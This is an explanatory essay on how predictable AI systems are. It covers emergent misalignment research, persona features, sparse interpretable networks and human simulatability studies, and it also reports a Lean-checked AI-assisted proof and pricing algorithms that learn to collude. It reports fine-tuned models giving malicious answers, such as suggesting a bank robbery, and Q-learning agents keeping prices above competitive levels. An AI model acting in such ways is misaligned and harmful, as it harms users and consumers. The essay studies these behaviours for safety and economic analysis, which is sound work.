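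Small changes in a network's design or starting weights could determine which algorithm it learned, and some networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm in parallel. Two networks can therefore give the same answer to every ordinary sum and still fail differently when something changes.

### Emergent misalignment

Modular addition has a known right answer. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found unexpected behaviour in GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI language model whose developers had no such guide. They fine-tuned the model, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of new examples. In this case, the examples were 6,000 requests for help with Python code, answered with code that contained security flaws the user was not told about. The fine-tuned model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. It did so about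 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original GPT-4o never did.

Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. "Misalignment" means that a model's behaviour conflicts with what its developers intend. They use "emergent" more loosely than Bedau or Wei and colleagues do, to mean only that narrow training led to broad misbehaviour. Training on secure code did not have this effect. Training on insecure code did not have it either when users had requested the code for a computer security class, so flawed code alone was not enough. Edward Turner and colleagues, who reproduced the effect in smaller models, report that a survey of experts before publication showed the result was highly unexpected.

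In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained to give bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Models trained on correct advice showed no such change.

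The effect also appeared when Wang and colleagues rewarded a model for being wrong instead of giving it bad answers to copy. A reward carries much less information than a written answer, so they suspected that the training was drawing on something already in the model.

How often misalignment occurs depends heavily on the experiment:

- *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and found that deception rose by 23 percentage points, but misalignment on a more general test by only 13.
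- *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found rates of 27% to 35% in models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice.
- *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) found rates of about 5% after training on unusual but harmless preferences. Another group had found 4% after training on bad code.

The last result doesn't fit well with the idea that harmful examples cause the effect. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that these rates depend on the judge, threshold and questions used, and that two models with similar rates can misbehave in quite different ways.

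### Persona features

Wang and colleagues then looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. The activity of a layer of neurons is a long list of numbers that seldom mean anything individually. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that learns to describe each such list as a combination of a few patterns, called features, from a large collection. Theirs had 2.1 million features. They searched these as follows:

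1. They gave 44 test questions to the model before and after fine-tuning, and recorded which features were active.
2. They picked out the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most.
3. They added each feature to the original model's activity as it ran, to see whether this caused misbehaviour, and subtracted the most effective ones from misaligned models.
4. They read the texts that activated the remaining features most strongly.

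Ten features stood out. The strongest, called the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the others respond to sarcasm.

This suggests an explanation for why training a model on insecure code also makes it behave badly in other ways. A language model learns from its training text to imitate many kinds of character, including villains. A villain would write insecure code, so imitating villains more strongly helps the model fit the new examples. But villains also do other bad things, and the model begins to do those too.

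The toxic persona feature also gave early warning of misalignment, which matters because a result is easy to explain once it is known. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on mixtures of good and bad examples. Misalignment appeared in their tests when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The feature became clearly more active with only 5% bad examples, when the models' answers still scored 0% for misalignment.

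Still, the warning came after training. It indicated what more data of the same kind would do, but did not show that the model with 5% bad data would ever misbehave. The researchers had also found the feature by studying models they already knew were misaligned. They call this a relatively easy case, because they knew what misbehaviour to look for and the fine-tuning was brief. When they ranked features without using the test questions, the toxic persona was still among the top 100, but they needed the known misbehaviour to confirm that it mattered.

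Later work mostly supports them. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four models whose parameters are public, and caused misalignment rates of up to 62% by adding a single feature. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified the relevant internal patterns before training any misaligned model, so these patterns are less likely to be just an after-the-fact description of the change.

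*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is more sceptical. In its experiments, a difference in length between the good and bad examples largely explained why a few good examples seemed to cure misalignment almost at once, an effect Wang and colleagues had also found. With the lengths matched, the models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly. The paper found only limited evidence of a stable internal sign of misalignment.

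### Forecasts from the training data

A more useful forecast would come before training. Researchers at Anthropic tried to make one with persona vectors, which represent a character trait as a direction in a model's internal activity. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) reports that they had another model write forty questions and five pairs of opposite instructions for each trait, such as to be flattering or candid. They collected ten answers to each combination of instruction and question used to build the vector, and kept only answers that showed the trait they were meant to show. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the vector is the average activity for answers with the trait minus the average for answers without it.

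Suppose the activity consisted of only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for flattering answers and (1, 1) for candid ones. The flattery vector would be the difference, (2, 0), so only the first number would matter. To assess a set of training examples, the Anthropic researchers compared its answers with the model's own answers to the same questions. If the first number averages 2.5 for the training answers and 1.2 for the model's own, the training answers are 1.3 units more flattering, and training on them should make the model more flattering. The researchers reported that, in two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, larger differences correlated with larger changes after training.

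Forecasting with persona vectors is probably the strongest evidence that making a network less opaque can improve advance prediction, because the forecast uses the network's internal activity and is made before the change. But someone has to name the trait first, so the method can miss a change that nobody thought to look for. A persona vector also shows only that a trait is associated with a direction in the network's internal activity. It doesn't explain how the network produces the trait, and it leaves most of the network unexplained.

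Forecasters can sometimes work without looking inside the model. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) poses more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a model on a particular dataset would increase a particular kind of misbehaviour. It scores forecasters by the chance that they rank a random case in which the misbehaviour increased above a random case in which it did not, so guessing scores 0.5. Leading language models that read samples of the data scored between 0.48 and 0.65.

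Chen and colleagues' own system scored 0.80 without access to the target model's weights. A language model reads the data and rates how strongly the data encourage each kind of misbehaviour. A simple formula combines these ratings with how common the misbehaviour usually is and how often the target model already shows it. The formula relies almost entirely on one rating, the data's strongest push towards *any* kind of misbehaviour. Chen and colleagues included this rating because earlier work, including Wang and colleagues', had traced emergent misalignment to a broadly bad character, not to the subject of the examples. Studying one network's internals may therefore have helped people forecast the behaviour of other networks whose internals they could not examine.

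A rival method uses a model's internal activity, but Chen and colleagues could not test it on the proprietary models in their study, so it is unclear how much white-box access would improve forecasts. Their own system classified about 70% of cases correctly when half were positive. They tested it only on fine-tuning with 1,000 examples and measured misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards, and accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation between questions. But they fitted their formula to scores from models that were already fine-tuned, so it could not replace the training. Activity before fine-tuning also cannot explain why different training data affect the same model differently.

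### Networks built to be easier to read

Researchers can train a network to be easier to explain, rather than trying to explain an ordinary one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by forcing most of a transformer's weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. This leaves each neuron with few connections to trace.

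The models learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers looked for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could do the task alone. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well. The circuit that closes quoted text with the right quotation mark has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double marks, and a later part of the network copies this information to the end of the text.

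Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, rather than counting them. Suppose, to simplify, that it predicts two closing brackets when the average is above 0.15. Two opening brackets in ten symbols average 0.2, which is enough. In twenty symbols they average only 0.1, so the network should wrongly treat the nested list as a simple one. Unmatched brackets in a comment before a simple list should cause the opposite error.

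Gao and colleagues tried both, and the network failed as they expected. Ordinary networks of similar ability made the same mistake with long lists. Understanding how the network worked let the researchers predict a failure they had not already seen, which the explanation of emergent misalignment had not done.

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary one of similar ability. For a given size, making a model sparser makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They explained only three circuits by hand, which they chose because the tasks looked simple, and each took about a day. They doubt that sparse models will ever match the most capable ones.

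They therefore also trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with "bridges" that translate between the two networks' internal activity. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extended the original idea and found that people can explain a substantial share of the non-zero weights one at a time in sparse models, but not in ordinary networks. But one weight can belong to many circuits and do something different in each, so explaining a weight in one task may not be enough to predict its effect in another.

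### Whether complex networks can be explained part by part

In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that research of this kind is mostly a mistake. They say large networks are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, whose behaviour comes from countless weak interactions. They note that meteorologists do not follow individual molecules, and that people often cannot say why they chose one parking space over another.

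Their best argument is that the weights of a leading model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can use has to be short. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, nobody would need such a large model. The addition network supports this, because its algorithm fits into a few lines, and so would an ordinary program that does the same job. People use large networks for tasks such as recognising pedestrians because nobody has found short rules for those tasks. A short explanation of such a network must leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

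Partial explanations can be useful despite this argument. The account of the bracket circuit leaves out nearly everything else in the network, yet it predicted an unusual case in which the network fails, although the account could not rule out other failures.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the poor record of attempts to trace the mechanisms inside networks. Google DeepMind cut back its work on sparse autoencoders after they did worse than a simpler method at detecting harmful requests. Researchers spent months finding neurons involved in a single task in a 70-billion-parameter model, and their explanation worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study patterns across many neurons than try to trace every mechanism.

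A month later, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find the toxic persona. This counts against the claim that the method had produced nothing of value, but it fits the rest of the argument. A persona feature, like a persona vector, is a pattern across many neurons, and Wang and colleagues did not explain how the network computes the one they found. The most useful forecasts about large models so far have been coarse-grained, the kind Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend.

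Interpretability researchers disagree about how much more is possible. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) answers the argument that neural networks are too complex to understand by saying that they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things. Researchers can run experiments on a network that biologists could never run on an animal. But Rule 30 is also closed, deterministic and human-made, and nobody can yet predict its centre column without running it. Potts also concedes that interpretability has had no clear success in AI safety. When GPT-4o became excessively flattering in 2025, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and, as far as the public knows, fixed it without studying its internal mechanisms.

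Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition, explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) that his team at Google DeepMind had turned from reverse-engineering whole networks to methods it could test on specific safety problems. According to Wiblin's summary of an interview, Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of interpretability research is probably dead.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao still defends the aim of complete understanding. He compares it to using a debugger on a faulty program instead of changing settings until the fault disappears. A fix that nobody understands may stop working without warning. He notes that explaining one simple behaviour in 2022 involved more than two dozen large components, whereas explaining similarly complex behaviour in sparse models now takes only about half a dozen small ones.

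A commenter on Gao's essay replied that the world is very detailed, that AI systems absorb much of this detail, and that no person could hold it all in mind. Answering one question at a time does not avoid the problem, because being certain of any answer requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the network overrides it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that, in practice, researchers who find one mechanism behind a behaviour often cannot tell whether others contribute to it, and that even a mechanism they have confirmed by experiment may not let them control the behaviour reliably.

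## Studies of how well people predict and follow transparent models

Gao and colleagues needed about a day to explain one small circuit in a network they had built to be readable. If a model is small enough, researchers can show people the entire calculation and ask them to predict what the model will do. These experiments test the common assumption that people who can see how a model works can anticipate its behaviour.

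### Calculating an output by hand

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 people to run a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network themselves. Each model had between two and five inputs and answered yes or no. For the regression and the network, participants filled in a worksheet that needed only simple arithmetic and a calculator. They then saw a slightly different input and had to give the model's new answer, this time without blanks for redoing the calculation. Slack and colleagues analysed the results of the 930 people who passed an addition test and said that they had tried to answer correctly:

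| Model | Right on the first input | Right on the changed input | Right on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Small neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Random guessing would give about 50% in the first two columns and 25% in the third. People did better than that on every task except the network with a changed input, where their results were statistically no better than guessing.

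Yet some of the network questions were easy. In one example, the network has two layers of three ReLUs, neurons that turn negative numbers into 0. For inputs of −85 and −17, the sums in the second layer are −0.83, −221.19 and −85.06, so all three neurons output 0 and the network's output is no. Participants then had to say what would happen if the first input were −89. The first sum stays the same because all its weights are 0, and the other two fall to about −232 and −89, so the output is still no. Participants had the earlier sums in front of them, so anyone who understood the worksheet could have seen that such a small change was unlikely to matter.

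The researchers also counted the operations each calculation required. One decision tree took 17 operations for one input and 32 for another, which followed a path twice as long. As the number of operations rose, accuracy clearly fell for decision trees but showed no clear trend for the other models. People consistently failed on the largest networks, which suggests a practical limit of around 100 operations. However, the study included no trees or regressions of that size, so the cause could be something else about neural networks.

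The chance of making a slip rises quickly with the length of a calculation. Someone who gets each operation right 99% of the time will complete 17 operations without a slip 84% of the time, 32 operations 72% of the time, and 100 operations 37% of the time. Such slips are a weak reason to call a model unpredictable, because a second attempt or a computer can correct them.

People may also skip the calculation. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people, using linear models that predicted New York apartment prices. One model used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and the other used eight. Some participants saw the model's coefficients (the amounts it adds or subtracts for each feature), and others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments, and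 the two models predicted the same price for nearly all of them.

In the first two experiments, with 1,250 and 750 people, participants studied ten apartments and then guessed what the model would predict for twelve new ones. Those who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model guessed best. To work out its prediction, they only had to add $350,000 per bathroom, $1,000 per square foot and a constant. Those who saw all eight coefficients did worst, behind even the people who saw none. The eight-feature model was simulatable, since anyone with a calculator could have worked out its predictions exactly, but that did not ensure that people would simulate it.

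### Noticing a transparent model's mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also tested whether people would notice when the model was badly wrong. They invented an apartment of 726 square feet with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two-feature model valued it $638,000 higher than a slightly larger apartment with one bathroom, because it adds the full value of each extra bathroom. When participants estimated what the apartment was worth, those who had seen the coefficients gave estimates closer to the model's inflated price than those who had not.

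This effect disappeared in the third experiment, in which 1,000 people estimated all the prices themselves before they saw the model. It returned in the fourth, with 800 people, except among those who read a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The researchers suggest that the coefficients overloaded people with information and made them overlook the odd layout. This is plausible, since the warning alone removed the difference.

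The experiment is evidence that transparency can make people worse at noticing a model's mistakes, not that it makes the model less predictable. People who could not see the coefficients were worse at predicting the model's output but better at judging what the apartment was worth. They seem to have assumed that the model would adjust for the strange layout, and so they guessed too low when asked what it would predict.

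The researchers themselves used the coefficients to predict the mistake. They saw that the model valued bathrooms highly regardless of the number of bedrooms, and they designed the apartment to exploit this. They note that this would have been harder with a black box. Transparency therefore helped in looking for a failure, although it distracted people who were trying to price an apartment.

### One input and every input

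Simulatability, the strictest of Lipton's levels of transparency, limits how surprising a model can be. By definition, a person can work out a simulatable model's output by hand, so no experiment could show that the output is unpredictable to someone willing to do the work. But this applies only to one known input at a time.

A model with 20 yes-or-no inputs has 1,048,576 input combinations. A person who spent one minute on each, eight hours a day, would need about six years to work through them all. Some models have patterns that make this unnecessary, but some questions about how a simple model behaves across all its inputs are hard even for computers. The person may also not know which inputs will come up. For example, the apartment model doesn't show how many one-bedroom apartments with three bathrooms people will ask it to price.

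Long runs are another exception. Anyone can simulate a single step of the program Antihydra but not the whole run, and nobody has proved whether it ever halts.

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested how well people answer questions about every case. They used signal temporal logic, a notation for rules about what a robot must do and when. For example, a formula can require a robot to stay below a certain height between two times, or to reach a place before a deadline. Researchers often call such specifications interpretable because every symbol has a definite meaning. Siu and his colleagues found 25 papers that made such claims, and none had tested them on people other than the authors.

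Their 62 participants looked at a game of capture the flag on a grid, together with a specification for the blue team's plans. They had to choose among three answers:

- Every plan that meets the specification wins.
- No plan can meet the specification.
- Some plans that meet the specification lose.

Suppose a specification requires a blue player only to reach the flag by step 20 and bring it home by step 40. Some plans that meet the specification win, but another might run into a red player on the way. A reader who stops after finding one winning plan will wrongly approve the specification.

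Participants were right 45% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. But half of the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards approval, so they were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for a single winning plan instead of considering all the possible plans.

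Translating the formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference, so unfamiliar symbols were probably not the main problem. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were just as confident when wrong as when right. All participants were new to this task, and longer training might have helped.

In earlier work by Greenman and colleagues, people checked whether one sequence of events satisfied a formula, and they did better than Siu's participants. This fits the idea that one case is easier to judge than all cases. But Greenman's participants had already studied this kind of logic and had only two answers to choose from, so the comparison is rough.

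### Explanations of models too large to calculate

Nobody can work through a large neural network by hand, so people often rely on simplified explanations of it. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether such explanations help people predict a network's answers. One of their networks classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another used personal records to estimate whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Thirty-two students first predicted a network's answers without explanations, then predicted the same answers again after seeing explanations.

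The researchers designed the tests to measure only the effect of the explanations. In one kind of test, students saw explanations for some examples and predicted the network's answers on others, so the explanations could not give the answers away. The network was wrong on half of the examples students had to predict, so they could not succeed by simply giving the correct answers. In the other kind, students saw an input and the network's answer, then predicted its answer to an altered version of the input.

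Without explanations, students were right about 63% of the time on reviews and 71% on incomes. Only two of the five kinds of explanation clearly helped:

- LIME, which lists the features that mattered most near one input and gives each a weight, raised accuracy on incomes by 11 percentage points.
- Prototypes, which show the most similar case that the model has learned, raised accuracy on altered inputs by about 10 points.

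One altered review shows how LIME could help. The original was "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", which the network rated positive. LIME attributed this mainly to "funny" and "moment". The altered version kept both words and replaced "sucks" with "bothers", so a reader could infer that the rating would stay positive. Three of six answers were right before the explanations, and five of six were right afterwards among students who saw LIME or prototypes.

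Even these results are uncertain. Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons, and about one would probably have looked significant by chance even if no explanation had helped. They also tested few students, so they could have missed real benefits. They found no sign that students' ratings of an explanation predicted whether it would help them.

Language models can write their own explanations, which are easier to read than lists of weights. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer variations on a question. For example, after seeing its answer to whether a cheetah could outrun a car, they might predict its answer for a sports car. Reading GPT-4's explanation raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4% and their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth conclude that the explanations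 help people, but the rise in confidence is the more important result because the gain in accuracy is so small.

AI systems that made the same kind of predictions gained more, by about 15 percentage points for a stronger system and 30 for a weaker one. But they may not be good substitutes for human participants. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that they can bypass the explanation, so they may succeed even when it is uninformative. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that the ordinary explanations of two language models did not help five AI predictors. After extra training, the models gave confident and specific explanations that helped weak predictors but misled strong ones.

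Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which parts of this text matter. They removed one sentence at a time and had the model generate a later sentence again, with no randomness in its choice of words. If the later sentence changed substantially, they counted it as depending on the removed one. They then asked 80 people which of four earlier sentences the later sentence depended on.

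Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody got more than 48%. Taking more time did not help. In one problem, a man runs sprints of 60 metres, and the model writes "Each sprint is 60 meters." That sentence depended on an earlier one, "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." The more obvious guess is the earlier sentence that gives the distance, but removing it made no important difference, perhaps because the model could still read the distance in the original question.

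This method misses some kinds of dependence. If two sentences contain the same information, removing either one may change nothing, even though the model needs at least one of them. People could not follow how the text led to the models' answers, but anyone who could solve the problems could predict those answers, because these were school mathematics problems that the models always solved.

*Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) used information from inside a model instead of the model's own account of itself. Eighty people wrote instructions for a chatbot that would give emotional support, and predicted traits such as empathy and flattery. The study also tested a chart of the model's persona vectors, the directions in its internal activity that correspond to traits. People's predictions differed significantly from the vectors' scores on 11 of the 15 analysable traits.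 Seeing the chart increased people's trust in the chatbot but did not change how often they revised their instructions.

The mismatch may partly reflect errors in the scores, which measured some traits poorly, especially the tendency to make things up. Participants also made these predictions before the chart appeared, so the mismatch shows how badly people guess without the chart but doesn't show whether the chart helps.

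These experiments with language models show that readable text is a poor substitute for an explanation of the model, and that people can feel they understand a system much better without becoming much better at predicting it. They do not show that a transparent model would surprise people, because nobody has explained how these models work.

### A proof with every step visible

People can also fail to follow something that is fully open to inspection. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points at which a certain function equals zero. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that it limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

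Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. There was no ordinary paper. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

In Lean, every step must follow from definitions, axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. A relatively small program, the kernel, checks this. The day after the announcement, the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports its main library of mathematics, certified the proof. 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026), a Chinese news report on their joint statement, describes four checks, based on questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published on 12 November:

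1. The code has to prove the right statement. Alpöge used the definition of the Riemann hypothesis that was already in the library, which experts had reviewed.
2. The code has to compile. Dozens of people reported that it did, and the proof files they exported were identical.
3. Nobody may have changed a definition or slipped in an extra axiom. Two programs compared the result with a separate file that stated the hypothesis using only the library.
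4. The proof must not rely on a fault in Lean itself. Several independently written kernels checked the exported proof, a file of 61.6 gigabytes. One took 27 minutes and 42 seconds, and another took 3 minutes and 15 seconds.

TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) calls the proof unreadable to humans. Someone who knows Lean can look up any line and check which earlier results it uses, but the whole proof is too long to read. At 1,000 lines a day for 250 days a year, reading the code once would take 68 years, and the reader would still have to work out how the parts fit together.

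Checking and understanding are therefore further apart in this proof than in Appel and Haken's proof of the four colour theorem. Appel and Haken could not check every case by hand, but they knew the method their program followed. Alpöge also knows something about how his proof works. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that, by his own account, he started in a simpler area of mathematics and steered the search towards one where he might combine two ideas, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion for a late part of the argument. But this falls far short of an explanation that other mathematicians could follow from beginning to end.

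The proof is an example of opacity that white-box access does not remove. No person has followed every step, but people can be confident that the proof is correct because programs have checked each one. It is not an example of unpredictable behaviour, since a finished proof does not do anything and every correctly working kernel will accept it.

At about the same time, Ravi Vakil posted a human-readable 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI. According to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. The other proof passed every check, although nobody had read it.

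On 25 November, Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reported that the proof still had no complete explanation for human readers. Konstantin Kakaes had written in Quanta Magazine on the day of the announcement that, if the code passed its checks, mathematicians would probably accept the proof before anyone understood it. Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years.

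## Simulations and cases of interacting algorithms

The people in these experiments worked with only one model. Many programs in use also respond to other programs, and someone who fully understands one program may know nothing about the others.

### The $23 million book

In the spring of 2011, two booksellers on Amazon were each offering a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology, for more than a million dollars. Used copies started at $35.54. Eisen writes in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that a researcher in his laboratory found the prices while trying to buy the book.

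Eisen followed the page and worked out both sellers' rules. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Each full round therefore multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.26843

Starting from the first price Eisen saw for profnath's copy, the rules give:

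| Round | profnath | bordeebook |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $1,730,046 | $2,198,177 |
| 1 | $2,194,440 | $2,788,232 |
| 2 | $2,783,492 | $3,536,674 |

These figures fit what Eisen saw. When he next looked, both prices were nearly $2.8 million and less than $5,000 apart, as the calculation gives after profnath's move in round 2. Bordeebook's price then rose to $3,536,675.57, within two dollars of the calculated price. Eight more rounds from there give about $23,698,700, and the actual peak, on 18 April, was $23,698,655.93. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because somebody had noticed, and bordeebook's followed it down to $134.97.

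Each rule makes some sense on its own. Eisen supposes that profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival. He guesses that bordeebook did not have the book and relied on its good reviews to attract a buyer at a price that would cover the cost of getting a copy elsewhere. Against a rival with a fixed price, either rule would have changed the seller's price once and then left it alone. Both prices kept rising because the product of the two multipliers was greater than 1. If bordeebook had used 1.001, the product would have been 0.9993, and both prices would have slowly fallen.

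Anyone who knew both pricing rules could have predicted the price increase without a simulation, since the price after *n* rounds is the starting price times 1.26843ⁿ. The spiral is therefore not weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, although neither program would have produced it alone. The formula does not predict when someone would intervene.

Each seller presumably knew its own rule but not the other's. This is a mild kind of opacity. In Burrell's classification it is secrecy, and Müller would call it shallow, because somebody had the missing information. Eisen recovered both multipliers by dividing one public price by the other. The sellers could have done the same, so inattention explains their surprise at least as well as opacity does.

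Neither seller knew the rules of the whole system, so the case of the book is consistent with the claim that surprise requires opacity. It does count against the idea that a market is transparent if every program in it is transparent to its owner.

### Pricing agents that learn

Researchers can remove this secrecy in a simulation because they have every program's code. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated a market in which two firms sold similar products and a learning program set each firm's price. Each unit cost 1 to make. At the competitive price of about 1.473, neither firm could earn more in a single period by changing its own price. A monopolist that owned both firms would have charged about 1.925.

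The programs used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Each program could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the two prices from the previous period. It kept a table with a row for each of the 225 possible pairs of previous prices and a column for each price it could charge next, which makes 3,375 cells. Each cell held an estimate of the long-run profit from charging that price in that situation. After every period, the program updated the one cell it had just used:

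new value = (1 − *α*) × old value + *α* × (profit + *δ* × highest value in the next row)

Here *α* is the learning rate, 0.15 in the main experiment, and *δ* is the weight on future profit, 0.95. Suppose a cell holds 5.0, the program earns 0.3, and the highest value in the row it reaches is 5.2. The new value is 0.85 × 5.0 + 0.15 × (0.3 + 0.95 × 5.2), or about 5.04.

A program that always chose the price with the highest value in its row might never try other prices, so the programs sometimes chose at random. In the main experiment, the chance of a random choice was 67% after 100,000 periods and 2% after a million. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and treated learning as complete when neither program's choices had changed for 100,000 periods. They did not tell the programs to cooperate, and the programs could communicate only through prices.

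Prices nearly always ended up above the competitive level. On a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the monopoly profit, the firms' profits averaged 85% in the main experiment, and between 70% and 90% across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration. The figure was 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

The researchers then tested what kept prices high. They forced one of a pair of trained programs to cut its price for a single period, then let both act as they had learned. If both had been charging 1.78, the rival typically cut its price to about 1.54 in the next period, and both returned to 1.78 within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the program that cut first lost more from this response than it had gained from the cut. When the researchers removed the programs' memory, so that they could not respond to a cut, profits were only slightly above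 the competitive level. When they lowered *δ* to 0.35, so that the programs gave much less weight to future profits, the average fell to 16%, and rounding to the nearest available price could account for most of that 16%.

These programs are transparent, since anyone can read every cell and each cell has a plain meaning. They are also easy to predict once learning has stopped. Two fixed tables always turn a given pair of prices into the same next pair, so anyone can work out future prices by looking up one row after another, and the prices must begin to repeat within 225 periods. Summarising what the programs do is harder. Calvano and colleagues point out that they knew what each program would do in any circumstances, but that the strategies differed so much between sessions that averaging them revealed no recognisable pattern.

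Nobody could predict what the programs would learn to store in their tables. Economists had long known that patient firms can keep prices high if each expects the other to respond to a cut, but this shows only that high prices are possible. Calvano and colleagues knew of no theorem guaranteeing that two such programs would ever settle into stable behaviour, and they used simulation because the problem seemed too hard to solve mathematically.

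Some of this uncertainty is chance, because the programs explore at random. Two identical programs settled on the same constant price in only about a quarter of sessions, and no one could have predicted which sessions without the random numbers. But chance does not explain why almost every session ended above the competitive price, which is a regular effect of two readable programs learning together.

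### Punishment or failure to learn

Economists count high prices as collusion only if they persist because each firm would lose by undercutting the other. Prices can also stay high because the pricing programs have not learned that undercutting would be profitable. Researchers now call the first outcome genuine collusion and the second spurious collusion. In 2008, Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak found that Q-learning programs could keep prices high even without memory or concern for the future, when no threat could be sustaining those prices.

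Chica, Guo and Lerman (2025), in *Learning to Charge More*, proved that the spurious kind can occur. Suppose every cell in both tables starts at 0, and both firms happen to charge the same high price in every period of exploration. That price earns a profit, so its cell rises above 0. The cells for lower prices stay at 0 because neither firm has tried them. When exploration ends, both programs choose the price with the highest value, so they keep charging the high price forever. The same argument works for the competitive price, so the firms' final price depends on the path of exploration. Such a run is very unlikely if exploration is long, and the proof doesn't establish how often lock-in happens. Chica and colleagues also give conditions under which the tables contain real punishments.

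To find out which kind Calvano and colleagues had produced, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market, stopped the learning and examined the tables. They reproduced the original test: a one-period price cut brought a price cut in return, and was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. They then made several further checks:

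- They forced one program to *raise* its price to the monopoly level. The rival still cut its own price in 960 pairs, from an average of 1.78 to about 1.51, as Epivent and Lambin had found earlier.
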